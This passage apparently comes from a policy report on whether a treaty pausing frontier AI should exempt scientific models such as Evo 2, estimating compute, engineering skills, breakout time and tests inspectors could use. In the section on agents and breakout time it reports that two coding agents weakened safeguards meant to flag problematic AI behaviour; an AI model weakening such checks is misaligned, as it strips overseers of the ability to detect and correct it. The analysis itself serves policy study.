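Exempted scientific training would occupy perhaps a few hundred engineers and, by 2026 standards, very few chips. One cluster of 2,048 H100s, probably the size Evo 2's developers used, could have trained all 22 of the biology, weather and materials models compared above in about three months at 40% utilisation. Even a few hundred engineers may matter, because one executive has estimated that fewer than 150 people can be trusted with the largest training budgets.

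### How long a run occupies a cluster

A run at MIRI's cap would occupy 2,048 H100s for:

10^24 ÷ (2,048 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.2 million seconds, or about 14 days

On 100,000 H100s, the same run takes about seven hours. Evo 2 would take about 16 hours on that larger cluster, which could therefore repeat the run about 560 times a year:

(100,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds) ÷ (2.25 × 10^24) ≈ 560

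The largest cluster in the world in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled about every seven months since. In November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies about 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. So the United States and China, which would lead MIRI's agreement, each have a single site that could repeat the largest published biological run within a day.

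Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Counting by 16-bit speed would give the same result for any chip that, like the H100, does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit.

The table assumes 40% utilisation throughout.

| Training | 2,048 H100s | 100,000 H100s | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^24 FLOP | 14 days | 7 hours | 36 minutes |
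| Evo 2 | 32 days | 16 hours | 80 minutes |
| All 22 scientific models, about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 months | 44 hours | 4 hours |
| One run of 10^26 FLOP | 4 years | 29 days | 2.5 days |

The owner of a very large cluster would train many scientific models side by side, because if Evo 2 alone were spread across a million chips, they would spend most of their time exchanging data. Utilisation may be much lower than 40%, but even at 14%, the lowest estimate for Evo 2, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could train all 22 models that scientists produced over five years in less than a week.

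### How large frontier runs are

Frontier training runs are smaller than many outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that Anthropic later confirmed that the figure includes post-training, and that many of the models took considerably less.

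A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 44 times the size of Evo 2's, so most of these Claude models are within a factor of 44 of a published genome model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's AI company, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 220 times as much as Evo 2. Kaplan's "most" also allows exceptions, and one commenter on backslashN's post thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

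An exemption that let scientists train with up to 10^26 FLOP would therefore allow runs as large as those behind many frontier models. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which is not exceptional, could finish such a run in about five months, whereas Evo 2's 2,048 would need about four years. Today's scientific projects are too small to sustain a cluster that could train a frontier model quickly, but a project with ten times as many chips would sustain one.

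backslashN worries that this undermines treaties that rely on tracking chips, since a hidden cluster could be smaller than their drafters supposed. The commenter replies that it depends on how much computation dangerous abilities require. On the commenter's guesses, repeating an early version of Fable with the better methods of late 2026 would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

### Experiments take more chips than final runs

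A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy Colossus 2 for less than three days, so final training runs can't keep the largest clusters busy. Much of a frontier laboratory's capacity serves customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI split its computation that year roughly evenly between research and running finished models.

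Most of the research half goes to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research computation with the estimated cost of training their released models. They took the research budgets of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from documents the companies filed before listing on the stock exchange, and used an earlier estimate for OpenAI. To price the final runs, they converted FLOP into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental rate of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Final runs came to 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models.

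The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of the estimated training cost comes from one video model, which Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, its share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, not FLOP. Chips do less arithmetic per hour during experiments, when they often sit idle until the next job starts or someone fixes a fault. But spending better measures how many chips a project ties up, since nobody else can use those chips while they sit idle.

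If Evo 2 had needed experiments on OpenAI's scale, the project would have used its 2,048 H100s for about 11 months instead of 32 days. At MiniMax's ratio, it would have needed them for less than five months. The project seems to have needed fewer experiments than either ratio implies. The smaller models and design tests that its developers published took about 8% as much computation as the final run. If the developers had the cluster for three months, the final run took at least a third of that time.

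Denain and Wu suggest why this might be typical. A company behind the frontier can copy what already works and skip the failed attempts, so a larger share of its budget should go to final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Developers of genome models are in much the same position because they can borrow methods from language models, as EDEN's developers did when they copied Llama's design.

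Counting experiments therefore makes scientific projects larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to frontier projects. If final runs use a third of the chip time in a genome project and a tenth in a frontier project, the gap between Evo 2 and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP grows from 44-fold to about 150-fold. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could support about 185 projects like Evo 2 in a year if each needed three times the chip time of its final run, or about 56 if each needed ten times. Scientists have published three models of that size since mid-2024. It would take about 425 such projects, each running on 2,048 chips all year, to occupy the research half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025.

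Most of these experiments would not need an exemption, because a cap applies to each run separately. Unless the treaty also set a yearly quota, a laboratory with permission for one large run could do dozens of smaller runs alongside it, subject to whatever approval those need.

A large run also doesn't always leave the developer with a cluster of its own. Evo 2's developers used NVIDIA's cloud service on Amazon's machines. Costa's *Massive Foundation Model for Biomolecular Sciences Now Available via NVIDIA BioNeMo* describes the service as offering "short-term access to large compute clusters". After the run, the chips were free for other customers. The same is true of the weather models trained on shared machines. A scientific laboratory would maintain a cluster through a pause only if it had enough work to fill the time between large runs.

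### How many engineers the runs need

Author lists give a rough upper limit on the number of people who trained each model. The GraphCast paper has 18 authors and the ESM3 paper 25, while the papers on AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 each have about 50. These lists include biologists who tested predictions in the laboratory, people who prepared data, and managers. The paper by Ku and colleagues on Evo 2's design and training software has 16 authors, including professors who supervised the work. Probably 10 to 15 people did most of the engineering for the largest published biological run, and fewer would have been enough for a weather model on 32 chips.

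At 15 engineers each, the seven models above 10^23 FLOP would have kept about 100 people busy. Counting all 22 models the same way gives 330, which is too high because some teams built several of them. Google DeepMind built five and ECMWF built three. A range of 100 to 300 people seems reasonable for published work. Drug companies' private projects would add to that, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

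MIRI estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier research. Scientific projects on the present scale could employ 3% to 10% of them if the true number is 3,000, and at most 1% if it is 30,000. An exemption that covered only projects like those of the past few years would leave nearly all frontier engineers to find other work.

David Luan, then head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab, gave a much smaller number in a 2025 interview. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, part of the book version of MIRI's agreement, Luan said he would trust "sub-150" people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. This is one executive's impression, and the number has probably grown as more companies have trained such models.

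Luan counted people fit to lead a very expensive training run, while MIRI counted everyone who could contribute to the research. The relevant number depends on what limits a return to frontier training. If a secret project or a restart needs thousands of researchers, the exemption preserves very little. But if it mainly needs a core of experienced people who can direct others, ten projects the size of Evo 2 could employ all 150 people in Luan's count.

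AI tools could make a small core of engineers more valuable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. If a pause left those tools in use, each engineer kept on could get more done, and a project would need fewer engineers.

### People who have moved between the two kinds of work

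Evo 2 drew on frontier expertise from the start. NVIDIA's engineers helped Evo 2's developers spread the training across many chips and make it faster. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, spent part of a sabbatical working on how to train with very long sequences. Arc Institute credits the resulting design with letting Evo 2 train on 30 times as much data as Evo 1. Marrogi and McCarty note that the original version of that design came out of a collaboration with TogetherAI, which also works on general language models.

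So an experienced frontier engineer can be useful on a genome model within months. Brockman's example is weaker evidence about movement in the other direction, because he had a frontier laboratory to return to and did not have to rely on what he had learned from working on DNA.

The developers of the ESM protein models show that the core of a training team can stay together outside a frontier company. They built ESM-2 at Meta, which disbanded the group in 2023 as it turned towards commercial AI. Several members then founded EvolutionaryScale with money from investors and trained ESM3, which has more than six times as many parameters as the largest ESM-2. In 2025 the team joined Biohub, a nonprofit, which funded their work and released ESMFold2 the following year.

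Google DeepMind already employs both scientists and frontier developers. Google trained AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast on its own chips with its JAX software, and it uses both to train its Gemini models. Oriol Vinyals, who co-wrote the GraphCast paper, has also helped lead Gemini's development. During a pause, the company could move engineers from Gemini to protein or weather models without changing their employer, chips or software, and could move them back just as easily.

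This would make a reserve team harder to notice. The book version of MIRI's agreement suggests that inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research and monitor where they work. Inspectors would then see an engineer move from OpenAI to a biology nonprofit, but they would miss one who changed projects inside Google DeepMind unless they tracked projects as well as employers.

### Whether idle laboratories would turn to science

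A pause would free a huge number of chips, but most would probably be used to serve customers. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year and still could not meet demand. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an analysis from May that found demand for AI output growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The owners of existing models could therefore sell the freed capacity.

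Dean and Larsen make a similar assumption in their example of a slowdown. Capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computation to 20%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, taking up about 70% of the computation freed from research. Chips that serve customers would stay powered and maintained with or without a scientific exemption. Under MIRI's draft, an exemption would mainly preserve the fast connections between chips, which inspectors might otherwise slow down.

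Scientific organizations could not easily outbid those customers. At the rental rates Denain and Wu used, 2,048 chips for 90 days cost between $7 million and $13 million, which a well-funded institute can afford. Renting 100,000 chips for a year costs between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion. Arc Institute's founding donors gave it $650 million, enough to rent that many chips for three to six months if it spent nothing on laboratories or staff.

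Frontier budgets are larger still. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Arc Institute's founding gift would have covered about six days of that spending. Frontier companies could not easily subsidise science from their own earnings either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes infrastructure plans that cost far more than the companies' current profits. If a pause meant these companies could no longer expect to have better models to sell, investors would press them to use every chip to earn revenue.

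Even if chips were free, there would be too little data to keep a large cluster busy with scientific training. In a year, 100,000 H100s provide about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. A model that used all of it, with Evo 2's parameters and data scaled up by the same factor, would have about 950 billion parameters and need about 220 trillion letters of DNA, 24 times as many as Evo 2 used. Hundreds of smaller models would need less data each, but it is hard to see who would want so many.

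These estimates could change in a long pause. Customers might lose interest in models that no longer improved, which would lower chip rental prices and let drug companies afford bigger training runs. A few years of DNA collection might also make those runs worthwhile. Scientific training would probably expand, but it is so small now that it could grow tenfold and still fill only a small part of the frontier companies' clusters.

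Keeping a core team is much cheaper than keeping a cluster in use. Suppose a company or government employed 150 engineers at $1 million a year each and had them run ten projects a year, each using as much chip time as Evo 2. The salaries would cost $150 million and the chips between $70 million and $130 million. The total is less than 1% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in late 2026. Even if the models didn't earn back their cost, a company that expected the pause to end might pay that much to keep its best engineers, and a government might pay it because a rival could be doing the same.

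## Would scientific training keep engineers ready for frontier work?

Training a large genome model would let engineers practice most of the skills used in the first stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict text. It would give them almost no practice at the reinforcement learning that later makes the model a capable agent, and little at running clusters of tens of thousands of chips. Training weather models or molecular structure predictors uses far fewer of these skills. The table compares Evo 2, a genome model and the strongest case, with GraphCast, a weather model, and AlphaFold 3, a structure predictor.

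| Skill | Evo 2 | GraphCast and AlphaFold 3 | What frontier training adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a model across thousands of chips | Strong practice, on about 2,000 chips | Little, since the parameters fit on one chip | More ways of splitting, on far more chips |
| Recovering from hardware failures | Some, with a failure every day or two | Very little | A failure every few hours or minutes, and more silent errors |
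| Low-precision arithmetic | Strong, with 8-bit numbers | None with 8-bit numbers | The same problem in larger models |
| Long inputs | Strong, up to 1 million letters | Some, with large grids and tables | Heavier use of attention |
| Data preparation | Some | Some | Text, code, images and synthetic data |
| Predicting results from small runs | Strong | Little, since full-size runs are cheap | The same method with new measurements |
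| Large-scale reinforcement learning | None | None | The whole skill |
| Building tasks for agents | None | None | The whole skill |

### What Evo 2's developers practised

Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, doesn't fit on one chip during training. At two bytes each, its parameters alone take up 81 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that a common optimiser needs six times as much memory as the parameters. A single copy of Evo 2 therefore needs at least eight H100s, even before counting intermediate results. By the same calculation, GraphCast needs about half a gigabyte and AlphaFold 3 about five. Their intermediate results can take much more. For example, AlphaFold's table of amino-acid pairs quadruples in size when a protein doubles in length. The developers of these two models learn to save memory,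 but they rarely have to split the model itself across chips.

Evo 2's developers wrote their own training software, Savanna, using components from open libraries for language models. Brixi and colleagues combined three ways of dividing the work. Data parallelism gives each group of chips different examples, tensor parallelism splits individual matrices among chips, and context parallelism splits a single long sequence. The team also used ZeRO-3, in which each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and optimiser data and fetches the other slices as needed.

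Frontier developers use these methods too. They often also put different layers on different chips and, in mixture-of-experts models, spread the specialised parts over many chips. Evo 2's developers did neither, but they had to weigh the same trade-off between saving memory by splitting a model more finely and adding communication between chips. They could therefore probably learn the remaining methods quickly.

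Software now provides part of this skill. NVIDIA's *Understanding the Language of Life's Biomolecules Across Evolution at a New Scale* includes a sample command for training the smaller Evo 2 model on eight GPUs. The user types a few options to set the amount of tensor and context parallelism and to turn on 8-bit arithmetic. A biologist can do that without knowing how these techniques work. Choosing the settings for 2,048 chips, or finding out why a run is slower than it should be, still takes experience.

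The most original engineering went into the convolutions in Evo 2's network design, StripedHyena 2. Each output of a convolution is a weighted sum of the current input and earlier ones:

y_t = h_0 x_t + h_1 x_(t−1) + h_2 x_(t−2) + …

The list of weights, h, is called a filter. StripedHyena 2 alternates among layers with three filter lengths: up to seven letters for local patterns, about 128 letters for medium-length patterns, and the whole sequence. A few attention layers in between help the model look up specific passages from much earlier.

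Existing software ran these layers inefficiently. NVIDIA's chips are fastest when they multiply one matrix by another, but ordinary convolution software applies a separate filter to each of the thousands of values that represent a letter, which leaves the fastest circuits idle. Ku and colleagues made groups of values share a filter and cut the sequence into blocks. If the filter is no longer than a block, everything that affects a block lies either in that block or in the one before it, so:

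output block = H_0 × current block + H_1 × previous block

H_0 and H_1 are small matrices that hold the filter's weights, and the chip can reuse them for every block. On H100s, the new layers ran about twice as fast as those of two rival designs. The code would be of little use for a transformer, but frontier developers also need people who can write such low-level software.

Training Evo 2 gave engineers similar practice with 8-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, against 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so small corrections can round to zero and large values can overflow. Engineers rescale the numbers before multiplying them and keep sensitive steps in higher precision. Brixi and colleagues used 8-bit numbers for the large matrix multiplications and for the steps that keep values within a normal range. The developers of GraphCast and AlphaFold 3 could not have practised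 this on their chips, because neither the TPU v4 nor the A100 has circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Extending Evo 2's input to 1 million DNA letters raised two problems that language model developers also face. The first was that the model had only seen positions up to 8,192, so Brixi and colleagues compressed the numbering of positions and adjusted the signal that encodes them each time the length doubled. The second was testing whether the model could use distant parts of its input. They hid 100 letters in up to a million letters of random DNA, repeated them at the end, and checked whether the model used the hidden copy to predict the repeat.

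The other problem was dividing each sequence among several chips. For a layer with a 128-letter filter, a chip needs only the last 127 letters from its neighbour. For the longest filters, the chips exchange data so that each one briefly holds a fraction of the values at every position in the sequence. Most language models use attention in far more of their layers, so their developers need different code for these exchanges.

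Data preparation skills carry over less well. Brixi and colleagues started with 16,704 genomes of animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have nuclei, containing about 10.7 trillion letters of DNA. They grouped genomes that differed by less than about 1%, kept one from each group, and removed short or incomplete stretches, which left 15,032 genomes and 6.98 trillion letters. Then they gave extra weight to DNA around genes and compared the mixture with a simpler one. Language model developers also remove duplicates and test mixtures, but knowing which DNA is informative doesn't help them choose web pages or computer code.

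The skill of predicting a large model's results from small runs carries over almost completely to frontier work. According to Arc Institute's *Evo*, the developers of the first Evo model trained over 300 models with 6 million to 1 billion parameters, using four designs and increasing amounts of computation. Comparing the best results at each amount of computation shows which design improves fastest, and extending the curve gives an estimate for a much larger model. On DNA read letter by letter, transformers improved more slowly than some alternatives. Frontier developers use the same procedure because trying several designs at full size is too expensive.

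Engineers could keep up this skill without any exemption. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on all 300 billion letters of Evo 1's dataset would take only about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. MIRI's draft would let a laboratory train such a model without telling anyone.

### Failures on very large clusters

One fault can stop a whole training run, and faults become more frequent as the cluster grows. Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, the usual reference point, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Wan and colleagues give more recent figures for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for Meta.

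| Training | GPUs | Interruptions | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (2025) | 1,000 | 28 separate runs in ten days, partly because of planned changes | – |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 | – | Up to 97% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Up to 16,384 | One every 3 hours | – |
| Meta (2026) | About 32,000 | One every 2.6 hours | 95% to 97% |
| Meta (2026) | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% with a new method |

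The interval for 32,000 GPUs is calculated from Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, assuming eight GPUs per server. Estimates for 100,000 GPUs vary. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes.

When a machine fails, replacing it and restarting the whole job from the last saved copy works well on up to about 32,000 GPUs. On 100,000 GPUs, Meta's restarts took up to ten minutes out of every 18. Even after Meta had put a lot of work into speeding up restarts, reconnecting 98,000 GPUs took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000.

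Salpekar and colleagues solved this by dividing the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others continue. The restarted group loads the latest parameters while the others complete a step, adds nothing to that step's correction, and is then back in sync. This cut the delay to three minutes. A cluster of this size also spans several buildings, and messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so engineers have to plan which chips exchange data most often. The scientific runs described so far were too small to need this recovery method or this planning.

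Some faults are also hard to notice. In silent data corruption, a chip that seems healthy produces wrong numbers. Because the chips combine their corrections at every step, one bad value can spread through the whole model. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values.

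*LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions from silent data corruption during 54 days of Llama 3's training, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini. At Llama 3's rate per chip, a cluster of 2,048 chips would have one such interruption about every ten weeks, and Evo 2's developers may never have had to deal with one.

They would have been more familiar with ordinary hardware failures. At Meta's two rates, 2,048 GPUs would have a failure every 15 to 41 hours. If each failure stopped training for half an hour, one to three days would be lost over three months, so failures probably explain little of Evo 2's unexpectedly long training time. GraphCast's 32 chips would have had about a one-in-four chance of any failure in four weeks, and AlphaFold 3's 256 chips would have had one or two failures in 20 days. Even Evo 2's developers may have had less practice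 than these numbers imply, because NVIDIA describes the platform they rented as "fully managed", and its staff presumably replaced the broken machines.

Many problems don't depend on cluster size, though. Wan and colleagues found that 41 of 62 illegal memory errors in large jobs came from the engineers' own code. To test a diagnostic tool, Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs that used only hundreds of GPUs. A scientific laboratory could do the same to train its staff. But Wan and colleagues warn that some code errors don't show up in small tests, and that settings chosen in small tests often work poorly on large clusters.

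A genome team with access to a much larger cluster would have little scientific reason to use all of it for one model. Evo 2's developers processed 16.8 million DNA letters in each training step, or about 8,200 per chip. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reduce that to 168 letters per chip, too few to use the chips efficiently. A team that wanted the practice could accept the waste. A run at MIRI's cap would last at least seven hours on 100,000 H100s, long enough for about 23 failures at Meta's rate. Such a run would not need an exemption, so a limit on FLOP does less to prevent this kind of practice than a limit on the size of connected clusters.

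### Reinforcement learning and tasks for agents

After the first stage of training, frontier developers use large-scale reinforcement learning. The model repeatedly attempts a task, such as fixing a bug or ordering something on a website. A program scores each attempt, and the developers adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The cluster has to run and train the model in the same process, and provide many isolated computing environments for it to work in. In July 2026, when OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that supplied those environments, the computation it used for reinforcement learning fell sharply, according to its September report *Research acceleration* (2026).

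In the closest equivalent in Evo 2's development, Brixi and colleagues had the model generate many pieces of DNA, scored them with other models, and kept the best, but they didn't use the scores to change Evo 2's parameters. A developer could do so, using a simulator or a laboratory test to produce the scores. Engineers would then practise the basic training loop, but not training on longer tasks in which an agent searches, writes code and corrects its own mistakes.

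Building those tasks has become a separate business. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 new companies doing this. Some copy real websites for agents to practise on, often for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. Developers can reuse them for later models, so a company could keep its collection during a pause and use it afterwards. The ability to invent harder tasks for a more capable model would be more difficult to preserve.

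Engineers can also get more practice in reinforcement learning from existing models than from scientific ones. MIRI's draft treaty allows post-training of up to 10^23 FLOP, enough to occupy 1,000 H100s for about three days at 40% utilisation. A company could therefore maintain some skill in reinforcement learning through small permitted projects, with or without the scientific exemption.

### Whether know-how fades

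Arguments for and against keeping a ready team assume that its skills would otherwise fade. The main source for this idea is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1995 study by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. The nuclear weapons designers they interviewed said they had learned over years from experienced colleagues and relied on judgement that no manual contained. Countries that built the bomb later often took longer than the original American project, even though the basic physics was no longer secret. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented. A later generation could still build them, but would have to rediscover much of the skill.

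AI engineers can write down more of what they know than weapons designers could. Savanna is public, and anyone can read how Meta restarts one part of a cluster while the rest keeps training. Software also runs the same way after five years in storage if suitable chips are still available. But a new team would have to adapt it to its own cluster, and small tests are least reliable for that work. Even during a normal run, engineers keep changing the code. Planned changes accounted for 17% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted across ByteDance's training jobs.

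People who move into science can take this knowledge with them. Sergey Edunov, a co-author of Meta's report on 100,000 GPUs, lists an affiliation with Genesis Molecular AI, a drug design company. Engineers who make such a move keep the knowledge for a while, but they probably have no cluster that large to use it on.

### Agents that already have the skills

By late 2026, coding agents offered another way to preserve these skills besides human practice. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how these agents were speeding up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

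An exemption is less important for keeping engineers ready because agents already do fairly well at monitoring long training runs, one of the main things people would practise on a large genome model. Agents are much worse at writing code to serve models, but engineers would keep practising that during a pause because companies would still be serving customers. The same code also helps with reinforcement learning, where the model has to produce a huge number of attempts.

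Agents can often fix problems as well as notice them. OpenAI's September report describes teams that used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with failed experiments. Attendance at these sessions fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that at Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

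An agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks can't necessarily look after a frontier run alone. The failures may include the faults that matter most, such as corruption that takes experts days to trace. OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and presumably picked the more suitable ones. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, agents succeeded without help only 35% of the time, up from 13% in March. EconoTimes notes that changes in what researchers delegated could explain part of the rise.

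Agents were also weaker at deciding what to try. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' judgement and said people had come up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model released earlier in 2026. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about the first stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

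Other measurements suggest that a team with agents could be much smaller. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, and nobody had to finish a training run with the remaining 60%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined actual progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the gain came from running large jobs.

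A pause would change what these figures mean. Agents don't retire or forget, and companies can run as many copies as their chips allow. Agents' knowledge normally goes out of date as training methods advance, but the methods would change slowly during a pause. Without new frontier models, though, agents would probably improve only a little, so companies would still need people for whatever agents did badly when the pause began. Companies would therefore depend more on human engineers in a pause that began in 2026 than in one that began a few years later.

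Engineers' hands-on practice may matter more for a safe restart than for a fast one. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A government rushing to build a forbidden system might accept that risk, but a company restarting carefully would need engineers who could tell whether an agent's repair was sound. Engineers learn to do that by working on real training runs, and large scientific projects would give them some of that experience.

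### The effect on breakout time

The estimate that the forbidden run would take 29 days, for 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, assumes that nothing interrupts training. If failures left only 80% of the time for training, as with Meta's new method, the run would take 37 days. At 44%, as with the older method, it would take 66. Losing the ability to recover quickly from failures on such a cluster would therefore add about a month. Evo 2's developers could not have learned that skill from their own run, so exempting projects of that size would not prevent the delay.

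A team could also avoid the problem by using a smaller cluster. On 32,000 H100s, where ordinary restarts leave about 96% of the time for training, the same run would take about 95 days. A genome team would already know the basic routine and would only have to use it more often.

The exemption could save more time before the run begins. Engineers who had spent the pause training genome models would have working software, recent experience with 8-bit arithmetic, and a tested procedure for choosing a design from small experiments. A scattered team would have to be rehired and then rebuild all of that. Rehiring and rebuilding might take several months, or less with good AI agents, but there is no direct measurement. Engineers who had worked only on models like GraphCast would save far less time, because most of their experience would be with jobs that standard software already handles.

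The saving also depends on whether frontier engineers would take up the exempted work. In August 2026, OpenAI placed extra restrictions on training its Astra model. Within a week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning for Astra fell by 59%, and an increase for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently found other training to do at short notice, but they moved between general-purpose models inside one company, which is much easier than moving to genomics.

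Even an experienced genome team would have only some of a frontier laboratory's skills. If the forbidden system were a highly capable agent, the team would still need large-scale reinforcement learning and suitable tasks, and its scientific work would not have prepared it for either. A company with stored tasks, current agents and engineers who serve customers would be closer to restarting frontier training, even if it had never trained a scientific model.

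## How can inspectors tell a scientific model from a general one?

The most useful single check is whether a model, or any earlier model it was built from, was trained on ordinary text. This separates weather, DNA and protein models from language models that developers have retrained for science. But inspectors would need access to training data and starting models that developers often don't publish, and the check doesn't settle how to treat a language model that is also a serious scientific tool.

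Developers' labels are little help. *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026) presents LOGOS, a model of proteins, molecules and materials with at most 8 billion parameters, as a step towards a "general-purpose" model for the natural sciences. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes Shanghai AI Laboratory's model of the same name as "scientific", but the model also writes computer code and does research on the web. Epoch AI puts Evo 2 and ESM3 in the same "general-purpose" category as frontier language models. A treaty that relied on these labels could restrict LOGOS and exempt Intern-S1-Pro, the opposite of what it should do if the aim is to stop general AI.

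### Four tests

Inspectors could look at a model's training data, its output, what it learns to predict, and its scores on general tasks.

To judge the training data, an inspector needs the whole dataset and a way to confirm that the developer used nothing else. A program can do most of the checking if the data is DNA or weather records, because ordinary text would stand out, although a determined developer might try to disguise it. Checking only the new data gives the wrong answer when that data is purely biological but the starting model was already trained on much of the web. It is also unclear how to classify scientific papers, which are both scientific data and English prose. Public information would rarely be enough. Of the 1,196 biology models in Epoch AI's database, 46% share their training data, 28% their training code and 23% their parameters.

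To judge a model by its output, an inspector needs the network's last layers and any software that converts their numbers into a usable form. The EU applies a test of this kind when it asks whether a model generates language. The test can miss a language model whose developer has limited it to a few fixed answers, even though the model keeps its other abilities and the developer could remove the limit. It can also flag a small model that only writes captions for microscope images.

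The training code shows what a model learns to predict, but this is the weakest of the four tests. Evo 2 and most chatbots both learn by predicting the next token, and ESM3's fill-in-the-blank training also comes from language processing. The code is more useful for checking later stages of training. Reinforcement learning on programming or web tasks would be a strong sign of a general agent, but the use of reinforcement learning alone would not be. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes improving the model with feedback on the proteins it generated, using a method similar to one used for chatbots.

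Scores on general tasks most closely measure what a pause is meant to control. Inspectors need a working copy of the model to get these scores, so they can use them to stop a run but not to decide whether to approve it before it starts. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, fail to recognise the question's format, or need only a little more training. Epoch AI similarly warns that if a developer leaves dangerous data out of training as a safeguard but publishes the parameters, other people can restore the missing ability by training the model further.

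The table applies these tests to five models, from the clearest case to the hardest.

| Model | Training data | Output | What it learns to predict | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Weather records | Weather values on a grid | The weather six hours ahead | Cannot attempt them |
| Evo 2 | DNA | DNA letters | The next letter | Can infer simple rules from examples |
| ESM3 | Protein sequences, structures and functions | The same, including keywords | Hidden parts of a protein's description | Cannot read a question |
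| C2S-Scale | General text, then cell data and biological text | Text | The next token | Its starting model can do many |
| Intern-S1-Pro | Text, images and scientific data | Text | The next token, then answers that earn rewards | Close to leading models of early 2026 |

### Weather and DNA

GraphCast is easy to classify because its input and output are both weather values on a grid, so nobody can type a question into it or get a sentence out. Inspectors would probably never look at it under MIRI's draft, because its training used slightly less than 10^22 FLOP and so would not have to be reported. Classification would be harder if a developer joined a weather model to a language model so that forecasters could question it in English.

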